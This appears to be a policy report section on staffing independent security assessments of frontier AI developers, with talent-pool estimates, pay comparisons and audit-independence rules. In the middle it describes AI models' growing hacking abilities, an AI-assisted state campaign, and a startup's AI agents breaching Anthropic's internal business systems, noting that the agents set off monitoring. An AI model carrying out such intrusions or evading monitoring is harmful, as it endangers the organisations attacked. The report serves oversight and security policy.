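No government publishes a count of people with top-tier experience, but some publish the size of the organisations that employ them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service* (2026), Cyber Command had 133 mission teams with about 6,200 people in 2018. Congress authorised up to 14 more teams in 2022. At the same average size, 147 full teams would have about 6,900 people.

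Most of them do not break into foreign networks. The Pentagon's 2015 plan for the original 133 teams assigned 13 to counter foreign hackers and 27 to carry out operations for military commanders. The other 93 were to defend military networks or provide analysis and planning. Even in the 40 most relevant teams, many members are linguists, analysts or planners.

Britain's National Cyber Force, which GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence run together, was meant to reach about 3,000 people by 2030. The NSA and CIA don't publish the size of their hacking units. There is also no good public figure for the size of CISA's red team, which lost contractors in 2025, or the military's.

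| Organisation | People | Share with hands-on experience | Hands-on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Command's mission teams | 6,900 (from published figures, if the new teams are full) | 30% are in the 40 relevant teams (published plan); a quarter of those (guess) | 520 |
| UK National Cyber Force | 3,000 (published goal) | 7.5%, the same as Cyber Command overall (guess) | 225 |
| NSA and CIA hacking units | 2,000 (guess) | A quarter (guess) | 500 |
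| CISA and US military red teams | 500 (guess) | Half (guess) | 250 |
| Total | 12,400 | | About 1,500 |

Nearly all of these 1,500 people have government jobs. An outside judge could borrow a few of them, but would otherwise have to hire people who have left those jobs. The next steps are all guesses.

| Filter | Guess | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Left within the past five years | 10% of the 1,500 leave each year, and others replace them | 750 |
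| Free and willing to work for an outside judge | One in four | 190 |
| Understands AI data centres | One in 20 | 9 |

The estimate of nine is rough. It would fall to about one if each of the three guesses in the second table were double the true value, and rise to about 75 if each were half of it. Multiplying the shares also assumes that they are unrelated, but people who understand AI data centres have often learned about them at a developer, which makes them less likely to be free. On the other hand, the estimate omits responders at private firms, most of Cyber Command's defenders, and the veterans of other allies such as Israel.

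The last filter matters most because it cuts the pool from 190 people to nine and is the easiest to avoid. A regulator could pair a former state hacker with an AI engineer, or give the hacker time to learn AI engineering. The pool would then be closer to 190, which is enough for several teams if the regulator could hire even a tenth of them.

Governments want more of these people themselves. Rudd told senators that American cyber forces were "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment" and described a planned training centre meant to build mastery. CSIS's *Commission on U.S. Cyber Force Generation*, which examined talent shortages among other problems, proposed in June a separate military service with about 20,000 active-duty members, up to 5,000 National Guard members and 6,000 civilians, the Congressional Research Service reports. Such a force would eventually produce many more veterans,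 but in its first years it would probably compete with any outside judge for the same experts.

### What former officers may use

Former officers keep their skills, but the law limits what they can share. Americans who have held a clearance are bound for life by the nondisclosure agreements they signed, and revealing secrets about intercepted communications can bring up to ten years in prison. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take all of a former CIA officer's profits from a book that the agency had not reviewed, even though the government did not claim in the case that the book contained classified information. Britain is stricter in one respect, because the Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it an offence for former members of the intelligence services to disclose anything about that work without permission, and prosecutors need not prove harm.

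Under these rules, a former NSA officer assessing a developer can still attack it with publicly known techniques, notice that its network is badly divided, and recommend isolating a machine. The officer can't demonstrate a secret method or explain that a defence is useless because the NSA has beaten it. The boundary between general skill and a secret method is often unclear, and a cautious person will avoid anything close to it. This would make the team less likely to find a way into a weak developer, probably most of all through routes that only a state would use.

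Agencies can get around this by issuing a briefing that leaves out its sources, or by getting a clearance for someone at the developer. A former officer needs the agency's permission for either. If the agency insisted on reviewing an assessment before the client saw it, the officer would have to give it a list of the developer's weaknesses.

Working for another country is even harder. In 2021 three former American intelligence and military operatives agreed to pay about $1.7 million to resolve charges over hacking services they had provided for the United Arab Emirates. Congress then barred people from doing security work for most foreign governments for 30 months after leaving certain sensitive intelligence jobs, unless they get a waiver. The ban could cover a job judging developers for Britain's AI Security Institute. If an officer's knowledge stays fresh for five years, as assumed in the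 estimate, waiting out the ban would take up half that time.

### How fast the knowledge ages

Five years is a guess, and the right figure depends on the kind of knowledge. Secret software flaws stop being useful when somebody else finds and fixes them. If they disappear at a steady rate, with the five-year median lifespan that RAND cites, an officer who left three years ago would still know roughly two-thirds of a former team's working flaws, and one who left ten years ago would know a quarter.

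AI is probably shortening those times. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations. In May 2026, soon after some of them got access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the count was about 3.6 times the 2025 level. If outsiders found an agency's secret flaws 3.6 times as fast, the median would fall from five years to about 17 months, and the officer who left three years ago would know only about a fifth of the flaws still working. That is close to a worst case, because the surge was also due to a lot of extra spending, and the flaws that companies find may not be the ones agencies are hiding.

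Knowledge of how an intelligence service makes decisions should stay useful for longer than knowledge of its software exploits. How it recruits an employee, picks a supplier to corrupt or decides that a target has become suspicious depends on people and institutions, which change slowly. An officer who retired eight years ago might be a poor guide to today's exploits but still an excellent critic of a company's programme against disloyal insiders.

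### What AI can already replace

If an AI model can break into systems as well as a state's best hackers, the scarcity of those hackers matters less. Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview, published in June, is the most careful public test of that idea. It separates finding a software flaw from turning it into a working attack.

Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend in exploiting flaws, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. The gain in finding flaws was less clear because older models were already good at it. The browser maker Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, and the security company Palo Alto Networks said frontier models did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. But Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring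 data, and raised four false alarms.

Mozilla also reported that the model hadn't found any entirely new classes of flaw. A model that equals the best public researchers would greatly improve tests against OC3 and perhaps OC4, but an OC5 team might still know a method that the model would miss. That limit may not last, since Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have since found weaknesses in cryptography.

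AI models' hacking abilities have improved extremely fast. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. A newer version of Mythos then completed all of the institute's simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The institute had estimated in February that models' hacking abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded that pace. At that rate, abilities would grow about 34-fold in two years, the length of a typical loan of staff. But a simulation's designers choose which flaws to include, so a perfect score shows only that a model can find and use the kinds of flaw they thought of.

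State attackers already use AI to do some of their work. Anthropic attributed 80% to 90% of the work in a 2025 campaign to its own model, Claude, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Attack Reveals New Risks for Industries and Regulators*, and investigators blamed a Chinese state-backed group. If AI did the same share of a red team's work, each expert could supervise five to ten times as many tests, and nine experts could do the work of 45 to 90. This assumes AI can take over the part that only experts can do now. Early users quoted in Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) found that skilled people still had to direct the models and check their results.

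AI also helps attackers below the top grade. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports a warning from the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that AI is increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of threats. As ordinary criminals acquire abilities that only states used to have, ordinary testers can too. An assessor who needed a veteran to imitate an OC4 attack in 2024 may soon need only a competent operator with a good model.

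### Cathedral and Anthropic

A test of this on a frontier developer became public in October 2026. Cathedral, a security startup founded months earlier by four former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, used AI agents to get into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that Cathedral got in through other companies' software and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models. Cathedral was working under an Anthropic programme that lets outsiders look for weaknesses.

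Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. It said that Cathedral had been unable to reach customers' conversations, source code or model weights, and that its own monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic cut off the access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had minimized its access to data.

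The 12-hour figure also excludes an earlier failed attempt. Anthropic said Cathedral spent days attacking Anthropic's own software before giving up and turning to the business software, according to Tangermann's *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (2026). Both companies have an interest in how people read the result, since Cathedral sells security tools to government and Anthropic wants customers to trust it. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the *Washington Post*. He judged the problem significant and said Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the story.

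An unnamed Trump administration official told the *Post* that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, the Chinese might not be far behind. That inference is reasonable for the business systems, which a capable foreign service could presumably also have reached. The test gives very little evidence either way about the weights, because Cathedral didn't reach them and a state would have more time, more people and better methods.

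Cathedral's success weakens the case that only veterans of state hacking can produce useful findings about a frontier developer. A young company with good AI tools found a serious weakness that Anthropic had missed. But commercial testers already make findings of this kind, and the agents set off Anthropic's monitoring, something a spy who wants to stay for a year has to avoid.

### What the tools leave out

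A spy who recruits people could use the information that Cathedral reached. Salary records can show who feels underpaid, and internal messages can show who works on the most advanced models and who is unhappy. An AI model could sort through this information and draft a friendly approach to an employee. Judging whether the company would notice the approach, or whether the employee would report it, requires someone who has recruited agents or caught them.

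Physical access is another gap. In October the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer pleaded not guilty. Whether or not the accusation is true, AI agents probing the company's software would not have found such a device, because finding one takes a physical search.

AI can partly check supply chains. A model can search millions of lines of a supplier's code for signs of tampering much faster than people can. But it can't tell from the code whether somebody altered a chip on its way to the data centre. A laboratory would have to take sample chips apart to find out. Knowing which of a developer's hundreds of suppliers a foreign service would try to corrupt, and how, again requires knowledge of tradecraft.

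AI is therefore changing which experts are scarce. It will probably make exploit writers much easier to replace than counterintelligence officers, hardware specialists and people who have planned a whole state operation. The estimate of 1,500 counts mainly hackers, so it may be a poor guide to how many of these other experts exist.

### Evidence that would settle it

The United States and Britain could replace several of the guesses with facts by publishing, in broad ranges, how many people have planned or carried out intrusions against well-defended targets and how many leave each year. Foreign intelligence services would learn little from a range such as "500 to 1,000", but legislators could use it to decide whether to plan for one team of assessors or ten.

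An experiment could test how far AI replaces experience. An agency would rebuild networks as they were before state hackers broke into them, choosing operations whose details are still secret. One team of ordinary commercial testers would attack each network with the best AI models, and a second team would do the same with veterans of state operations added. If the first team found the state's route about as often as the second, over a dozen or more cases, a regulator could stop competing for former state hackers. The veterans would need to have no prior knowledge of the operations. The agency would also need to include some of its own undetected intrusions, because a set of only detected operations would have the same bias as the responders' files.

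The experiment would have to cover spies and hardware as well as software. Organisers could hide devices in offices, slip altered parts into deliveries and ask some employees to pose as recruited spies, then record which team found each one. If the AI-equipped testers matched the veterans on software but missed the spies and the hardware, a regulator would know to spend its money on former counterintelligence officers and hardware specialists.

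## Whether public bodies can pay for these people

A developer can offer a former state hacker or counterintelligence officer far more money than a regulator can. The gap is easy to measure because employers publish salary ranges in job adverts. It is harder to tell whether better pay would be enough to bring these people into public bodies, which also tend to hire slowly.

### What each employer offers

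US federal agencies pay most professional staff on a scale of 15 grades. In 2026 an employee in grades 13 to 15 in Washington earns between $121,785 and $197,200, according to the federal personnel office, OPM. The higher figure is a legal cap. It matters most near San Francisco, where the leading developers have their headquarters. FEDweek's *Salary Table 2026-SF* shows that an employee in grade 15 there reaches the cap on the third of ten steps, so the other seven bring no raise. A separate scheme for senior technical staff pays up to $228,000, according to the Federal Register (2026).

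Government staff whose work is close to state hacking may earn much less. The US Department of War's *IT Cybersecurity Specialist (CustSpt/Infosec)* (2026), a support job for Cyber Command, pays between $50,460 and $133,142. A regulator could offer some of these people more than they earn now, but it would still have to compete with developers.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes CISA, has a special pay system for cybersecurity staff. DHS's *Career Tracks* puts typical starting pay for experienced technical staff in 2025 at $106,700 to $214,500, with 10% more around Washington.

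The New York State Department of Financial Services offers $127,507 to $160,911 for a post in DIGIT, the office that administers the RAISE Act (*Assistant Director for Policy, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)*, 2026). It also advertised a job at $172,787 to $213,995, but the person hired would lead its Cybersecurity Intelligence Unit rather than work in DIGIT (*Deputy Superintendent for Cybersecurity Intelligence*, 2026). Even the state's chief AI officer was to earn no more than $207,762 (New York State Office of Information Technology Services, *Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer*, 2024).

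California has budgeted an average of about $263,000 for each of eight AI enforcement posts at its Department of Justice, which covers benefits and other costs as well as salary. Britain's AI Security Institute advertised technical jobs in 2025 at roughly £65,000 to £145,000, much of it an allowance on top of civil service pay. ClearanceJobs, an American recruitment site, has put average pay for people with security clearances at $115,000 to $120,000 across all occupations.

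Developers' pay starts well above all of these. OpenAI offers $325,000 to $405,000, plus shares, for a *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* (2025) in New York, San Francisco or Seattle. Its more senior *Global Detection and Response Lead* job pays up to $490,000. Anthropic offers $300,000 to $405,000 for a *Security Engineer, Detection & Response* (2026).

| Employer and post | Pay per year | Year | Source |
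|---|---|---|---|
| US federal scale, grades 13–15, Washington | $121,785–$197,200 | 2026 | OPM |
| DHS special system, experienced technical staff | $106,700–$214,500 | 2025 | DHS |
| New York, DIGIT assistant director | $127,507–$160,911 | 2026 | New York State Department of Financial Services |
| New York, head of financial cyber intelligence | $172,787–$213,995 | 2026 | New York State Department of Financial Services |
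| California Department of Justice, AI enforcement | Under $263,000 on average | 2026 | State budget |
| EU AI Office | About $55,000–$120,000, lightly taxed | 2025 | Transformer |
| UK AI Security Institute, technical staff | £65,000–£145,000 (about $88,000–$196,000) | 2025 | Job advertisements |
| Americans with clearances, all occupations | About $115,000–$120,000 on average | 2023–24 | ClearanceJobs |
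| OpenAI, insider-threat engineer | $325,000–$405,000 plus shares | 2025 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, head of detection and response | $347,000–$490,000 plus shares | Undated | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, detection and response engineer | $300,000–$405,000 | 2026 | Anthropic |

Low tax narrows the pay gap for the EU's staff but does not close it. An engineer on $325,000 who paid 40% in tax would keep $195,000, while the best-paid AI Office recruit would have at most $120,000 even with no tax.

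### What a clearance is worth

Americans need a federal agency, or a contractor that does classified work, to sponsor them for a security clearance. Investigators then look into their finances, foreign contacts and past conduct. Getting a Top Secret clearance took roughly eight months in 2025.

That delay is the main reason cleared people earn more. Suppose a contractor makes $5,000 a month from each filled post, after paying the employee. Waiting eight months for a clearance would cost it $40,000, so it could sensibly offer up to that much extra to someone who can start now. Contractors pay this premium for availability, so a cleared accountant can earn it too.

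A regulator that does no classified work would gain little from paying this premium, and anyone who joined it would lose their access to secrets and see their clearance become inactive. Another sponsor can usually revive a clearance within two years without a full new investigation. A former NSA officer who wanted to return to classified work after five years at DIGIT would probably need a new investigation.

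A developer with classified government contracts can keep an employee's clearance active. Anthropic lists a Top Secret clearance as a useful qualification for a threat-intelligence job paying $300,000 to $320,000. But another of its threat-intelligence jobs, *Security Engineer* (2026), pays $320,000 to $405,000, so developers seem to be paying for skill, and there is no sign that the clearance itself adds much to the salary.

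New York could borrow an officer from an agency, which would keep the officer's clearance active. It could also ask DHS to sponsor a clearance, as DHS already does for some state officials.

### Five years at DIGIT or OpenAI

OpenAI's insider-threat job is available in New York City, so comparing it with a DIGIT post there needs no adjustment for the cost of living. In the middle of the advertised range, a DIGIT assistant director earns about $144,000, plus a $4,000 supplement for working in or near the city, while the OpenAI engineer earns $365,000. The gap is about $217,000 a year, or $1.08 million over five years, before tax and assuming no raises.

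OpenAI's advertisement doesn't give the value of the shares. If they were worth $200,000 a year when granted (an invented figure), the five-year gap would grow to about $2.08 million. It would be $3.08 million if the shares then doubled in value, and $1.08 million if they became worthless. Transformer reported in 2025 that technical workers at top AI companies can easily earn packages worth seven figures. Someone who took the DIGIT job over one paying $1 million a year would give up about $4.3 million over five years, though packages that large are probably more common among AI researchers than among security staff.

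New York's pay is little more competitive for senior jobs. The city's head of the Cybersecurity Intelligence Unit would earn about $197,000 and OpenAI's head of detection and response about $418,500, again using the middle of each salary range. Over five years, that difference also comes to $1.1 million.

The state job has a 37.5-hour week with no compulsory overtime, while Anthropic expects its incident responders to take turns on call. State employees can also have their remaining federal student loans cancelled after ten years of payments. These benefits might persuade someone to turn down a slightly better offer, but OpenAI's salary is about two and a half times DIGIT's.

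### What else moves people

Some specialists accept less money for public work. The British institute recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung, who had worked at OpenAI, according to Transformer. But a former intelligence officer who wants to keep fighting foreign spies can do that at a developer. Anthropic's *Security Engineer* job advertisement describes the company as "one of the most interesting targets in the world" for state attackers. It also lists Washington, where many NSA and CIA veterans live, as a location. DIGIT's jobs are in Albany or New York City and mostly involve reviewing documents.

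Slow procedures stop even people who have already accepted government pay from moving to agencies that want them. A federal programme lets cybersecurity staff work temporarily at another agency. HSToday's *GAO* reports that by May 2026, 634 employees had applied and agencies had advertised at least 106 positions, but only eight applicants had been approved. OPM has effectively suspended the programme, citing low participation. Most of these applicants were probably not experts in state tradecraft, but a regulator that hopes to borrow such experts could face the same delays.

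Outside recruits face more hurdles. For its special posts, DHS requires a clearance, a drug test, and online and supervised exams, and it may put new staff on probation for three years. Job security used to be a strong reason to work for the federal government, but it is a weaker one now that CISA has lost almost a third of its workforce.

Nationality and visa rules exclude other candidates. New York's financial regulator won't sponsor work visas, so a veteran of British or Israeli intelligence would need the right to work in the United States on some other basis. Anthropic sponsors visas for qualified candidates, according to a repost of its *Security Engineer* job ad. The British institute accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical roles, while the EU AI Office takes only EU citizens.

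Later job prospects may help a regulator recruit. Experience of assessing several developers would make someone valuable to any of them, so candidates might accept a low salary for a few years to get it. The prospect of a job with a developer could also make an assessor reluctant to fail it.

### Bodies that escaped normal pay scales

DHS can already pay close to what developers do. eCFR's *Cybersecurity Talent Management System (CTMS)* (2021) lets it pay salaries up to the vice president's, which is $292,300 in 2026. For fixed-term staff whom the secretary approves by name, the limit is one and a half times a cabinet secretary's salary, or about $380,000. This higher limit is above the midpoint of OpenAI's salary range for an insider-threat engineer, excluding shares.

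The system has still hired far fewer people than DHS planned. Congress authorised it in 2014 and DHS launched it in 2021. In the system's first fiscal year, DHS hoped to make 150 offers but hired 21 people, according to Nextgov's *DHS cyber talent management system boasts just 80 hires* (2023). By June 2024 it had made 345 offers and employed 189 people through the system, according to Government Executive's *DHS cyber hiring program got off on the wrong foot, CIO says* (2024). FEDagent's *DHS Hiring Practices Undermine Law Enforcement Staffing Surge* summarises a later inspector general's report that found several hundred hires against an expected 2,000. The inspector general blamed the department's wider trouble hiring technical staff on inconsistent procedures, complex clearance rules and better pay in the private sector.

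A lack of applicants can't fully explain the shortfall. Hysen (2024), then the department's chief information officer, told Congress that more than 1,000 people had already passed its assessments and were available to hire. Some were presumably early in their careers, and a general exam doesn't show that someone knows how a foreign intelligence service works. The programme is good evidence that raising a pay cap isn't enough by itself. It is much weaker evidence about whether top experts would join for $380,000, because DHS starting salaries are typically far below that.

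Special pay can also go to the wrong staff. CISA gave retention bonuses meant for cybersecurity experts to employees without critical cybersecurity skills, as FedScoop's *DHS watchdog finds mismanagement in critical cyber talent program* reports.

The British institute is the best example of success. By August 2025, less than two years after the government set it up, it had about 250 staff. It pays more than normal civil service rates, but it also began with £100 million, avoided much of the usual bureaucracy and could recruit abroad. The EU AI Office had lower pay, slower hiring, less money and a citizenship rule, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of pay. The institute mainly recruits people to study AI models, so it is also unclear whether its pay would attract many former state hackers.

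### Paying for a small team

New York can make developers pay for higher salaries, because the fees it charges them under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) can cover staff costs. Paying three specialists $365,000 each instead of about $148,000 would cost about $650,000 more a year. Split equally among five developers, that is $130,000 each, or less than 0.03% of the $500 million revenue threshold for a "large" developer.

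Few states have such a source of money. In a November survey of state technology chiefs, 56% had no dedicated AI budget and 75% called insufficient staffing a major challenge, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). The article also describes a draft federal bill that would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, more than six times its current funding. CAISI could then hire many more people, but a larger budget would not by itself raise the federal pay cap.

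New York's supervision of cryptocurrency shows the same limit. The state's financial regulator charges cryptocurrency companies for their own supervision, CoinGeek reports. But the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Virtual Currency Specialist* (2026) still lists a salary on the ordinary state scale, $111,708 to $137,590. The fees can pay for more supervisors, but they haven't raised salaries to the level AI developers pay.

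DIGIT would therefore need a special pay band as well as fees. Its advertised posts have no numbered state grade, which may give it some freedom, though the state's budget division must approve each appointment. Legislators might object to paying an assessor more than the governor, who earns $250,000. A band limited to three people with proven experience of nation-state operations would be easier to defend than a general raise, and would avoid CISA's mistake of paying bonuses to people who lacked the skills.

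Fixed terms would reduce the salary experts lose by taking the job. An expert who spent two years at DIGIT and then joined OpenAI would give up about $434,000, compared with $1.08 million over five years, and might still be able to revive an old clearance. The state would get someone with fairly current knowledge, but it would have to recruit and train a replacement every two years.

State pay scales don't apply to contractors. DIGIT already expects to use some. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Assistant Director for Operations, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)* (2026) lists overseeing them among the job's duties. Four testers earning $400,000 a year each would cost about $431,000 for a 14-week test, or roughly $860,000 if the firm charged double to cover overheads and profit. The fees could pay for that if DIGIT gained the power to commission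 security tests. But the state would still need its own expert to judge the testers' work, and that person would be the hardest to hire on a state salary.

### How to tell whether pay is the obstacle

New York doesn't know whether its salaries are too low for former state hackers, because it hasn't asked for any in its DIGIT listings. It could find out by advertising one post for someone with that experience at its current pay and promising a decision within 60 days. If several qualified people applied and one accepted, pay would not be the obstacle. If good candidates dropped out on hearing the salary, the state could advertise again at $365,000. If that failed too, it would suggest that such people are too scarce or don't want this kind of work.

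DHS could use its existing powers to run a larger test, offering people with experience of state operations ten fixed-term posts at close to $380,000 and ten similar posts at its usual rates, with the same hiring process for both. A much higher acceptance rate for the better-paid posts would show that salary was limiting recruitment. If people in both groups accepted offers but withdrew before their clearances came through, the department should spend its money on faster vetting instead. DHS can measure the delays because, according to GAO, it revised its rules for reporting hiring times in 2024 and moved all its branches to one hiring platform. It would also have to ask each person who withdrew why, because a vacancy alone wouldn't show whether the candidate had refused the salary or given up waiting.

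## Whether financial-audit independence rules can work here

An assessor that also sells training to a developer, or whose staff hope to work for that developer, has a reason to judge it leniently. Financial auditors have long had the same problem, and the United States tightened its rules after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Brundage and colleagues note that Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing. A harsh audit could have cost Andersen both fees. Andersen was also auditing work it had helped to design.

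### The rules for auditors of listed companies

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling certain services to companies they audit, such as bookkeeping, designing financial computer systems and running internal audits. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted detailed rules the next year. *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* contains the main ones.

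| Rule | What it was meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| An auditor can't sell a client the banned services, and the board members who oversee the audit must approve any others in advance | Auditors checking their own work or protecting a consulting contract |
| Partners must leave an audit after five or seven years, depending on their role | Partners growing too close to the client's managers |
| A firm can't audit a company if certain of its managers were on the firm's audit team within the previous year | Auditors pleasing a future employer |
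| Audit partners can't earn pay for selling a client other services | Auditors acting as salespeople |
| Companies must disclose what they pay their auditor for audits and for other services | Auditors hiding how much business they could lose |

Auditors can follow all of these and still fail the SEC's general test, which requires independence "both in fact and in appearance", as JD Supra explains. Appearance counts because accurate accounts are of little use if investors don't trust them, a point the SEC takes from a 1984 Supreme Court opinion. But rules about appearance can become too strict. In 2020 the SEC narrowed its rules to ties that were more likely to affect an auditor's judgment. The old rules could cause problems, for example, for an audit partner who was still repaying student loans.

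The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the model for the "auditor of auditors" proposed for AI, inspects financial auditors' work. A company has little reason to complain about a lenient audit, so someone else has to check for leniency. The board's inspectors have repeatedly criticised auditors for ticking boxes. *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (Cohn, 2026) describes better results in the latest reports on the six largest firms.

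The financial-audit system that AI oversight might copy is still changing. In June 2026 the PCAOB proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. The SEC is also reviewing its independence rules, though its chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, denied wanting to weaken them (Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*).

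### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make auditors honest comes from pollution control in Gujarat, India, where factories with high pollution potential had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a different arrangement. The others still chose and paid their own auditors.

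In the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, about $900. Factories in the old system typically paid 24,000, which was less than the estimated cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were probably inventing them. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' earned more, and the least accurate earned less.

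Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particles in boiler smoke, they reported 7% of factories over the limit, while the repeat visits showed 59% over it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Average pollution also fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation, mostly because the dirtiest factories cut their emissions.

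These figures suggest that auditors in the old system hid roughly two-thirds of violations (29 out of 44), since about 44% of the repeat readings were over the limit. In the new system, they hid about one in seven. Both estimates assume that auditors rarely reported a reading as over the limit when it was under.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing bad auditors with good ones. Gujarat's existing rules included a limit of three consecutive years for a firm auditing the same factory and a power for the regulator to ban auditors who filed false reports, but neither had stopped the cheating.

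The regulator adopted random assignment, set fees and rechecks in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the research. But the experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which Duflo and colleagues took as a sign that the bonus had an effect of its own. They doubted that some of the other parts would work alone. For instance, if factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable to an auditor even with a central fund and rechecks.

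### Rechecking a security assessment

The Gujarat system worked because a second team could measure the same chimney about ten days later. Nobody can measure a developer's resistance to a state attacker that way. If a second red team gets in where the first failed, the first may have been lenient, less skilled or unlucky.

There would also be far fewer assessments to recheck. A team in Gujarat could audit up to 15 factories a year. If each audit had an independent 20% chance of being rechecked, a team with a full load would have only about a 3.5% chance of going a year without a recheck (0.8¹⁵). At the same rate, a firm that assessed one AI developer a year would have about a 51% chance of going three years without one (0.8³). An oversight body would therefore have to recheck most or all of the AI assessments.

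It could also plant a weakness and see whether the assessor reports it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector notices. At a developer, a trusted employee might leave a working password on a server for a week. This would catch an assessor who was lazy or covering for the client, but not one who didn't know how states break in.

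### Assessors that also sell to developers

Some services that security firms sell to developers create worse conflicts of interest than others. A firm would be judging its own work if it assessed a network it had designed, or tested whether defenders it had trained could spot an attack. A firm that only sells the developer private penetration tests has less of its own work to defend, but it could still lose a good customer by giving an unfavorable verdict.

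A firm can also be too harsh. If it sells security products, it might exaggerate a problem and then offer to fix it. Anthropic has accused one seller of security tools, Cathedral, of exaggerating. An assessor that works for one developer might be tempted to fail that developer's rivals. Sarbanes-Oxley's ban on other services would address the first conflict of interest but not the second, because it covers only what an auditor sells to the company it audits.

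Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards that resemble the SEC's. The lead auditor couldn't own shares in the developer, and anyone else on the audit would have to disclose theirs. Auditing firms would keep consulting separate from auditing and avoid depending on one client for much of their income. Regulators in other fields often start to worry when a client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, but Brundage and colleagues say AI may need a higher limit because there are so few clients. An assessor paid equally by five frontier developers, with no other clients, would get 20% of its income from each.

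They also want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. The SEC's version covers only certain management jobs, so a tester who joined OpenAI as an ordinary security engineer might fall outside it. Moves from developers to auditors matter at least as much in AI. Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a waiting period would have temporarily kept those recruits from assessing their former employers. Former employees of a private company may be unable to sell their shares quickly, so they could still have a financial interest in it after the waiting period.

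These safeguards become stricter as an audit offers more assurance. The most basic audits would need standard conflict-of-interest disclosures, the next level would add waiting periods and limits on revenue, and AAL-3 would require strict separation from consulting. This makes sense for most kinds of audit, but judging resistance to state attackers belongs near the top of the scale, where the rules would be strictest and the fewest experts are available.

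Outsiders can't yet tell which assessors would meet such rules, because assessors' contracts are usually confidential. METR and Irregular have published details of some of their evaluations, and OpenAI has published excerpts from its testing agreements. Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessors without naming them, according to Brundage and colleagues. Knowing who an assessor's client is doesn't show how much the client pays or what else it buys from the assessor.

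### Ten firms become two

Strict independence rules could disqualify most of the firms in a small market. Suppose ten firms can imitate a state attack on a particular developer. Six already sell that developer tests, training or advice, and two others share an owner with the developer or with the cloud company that runs its models. If the rules exclude all eight, two firms remain.

Rotation would then only alternate between those two firms. Each would have a reason to work carefully, because the other would take over in a few years and might find its mistakes. But each would also have a reason not to embarrass the other, and the developer would never face a third firm's methods. If one firm sold the developer advice during its years off, the other would have no firm to rotate with. The same could happen for a year if one of either firm's testers became the developer's head of security.

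The United States requires audit partners to rotate, but not audit firms, even though financial auditing has many more firms than AI assessment. Three former SEC chairmen had testified in favour of rotating firms, as Duflo and colleagues note. AI developers' assessors would also find it easier to rotate only the people in charge, but this wouldn't suit a firm with only one veteran of state operations. The SEC can exempt some small accounting firms from partner rotation, and most specialist AI assessors would probably need a similar exemption. Brundage and colleagues estimate that METR has 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20.

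Narrower rules would leave more firms eligible. Suppose three of the six suppliers have sold the developer only private tests and earn little from it, so the regulator lets them assess it. The regulator might also accept one of the two co-owned firms. The SEC's rules are a partial model, because they sometimes let an auditor work for a company that shares an owner with its client. Seward & Kissel's *Securities and Exchange Commission Adopts Amendments to Auditor* explains that the SEC considers whether the audited company is financially important to that owner, and still applies its general independence test if it isn't. With these exceptions, the developer would have six possible assessors.

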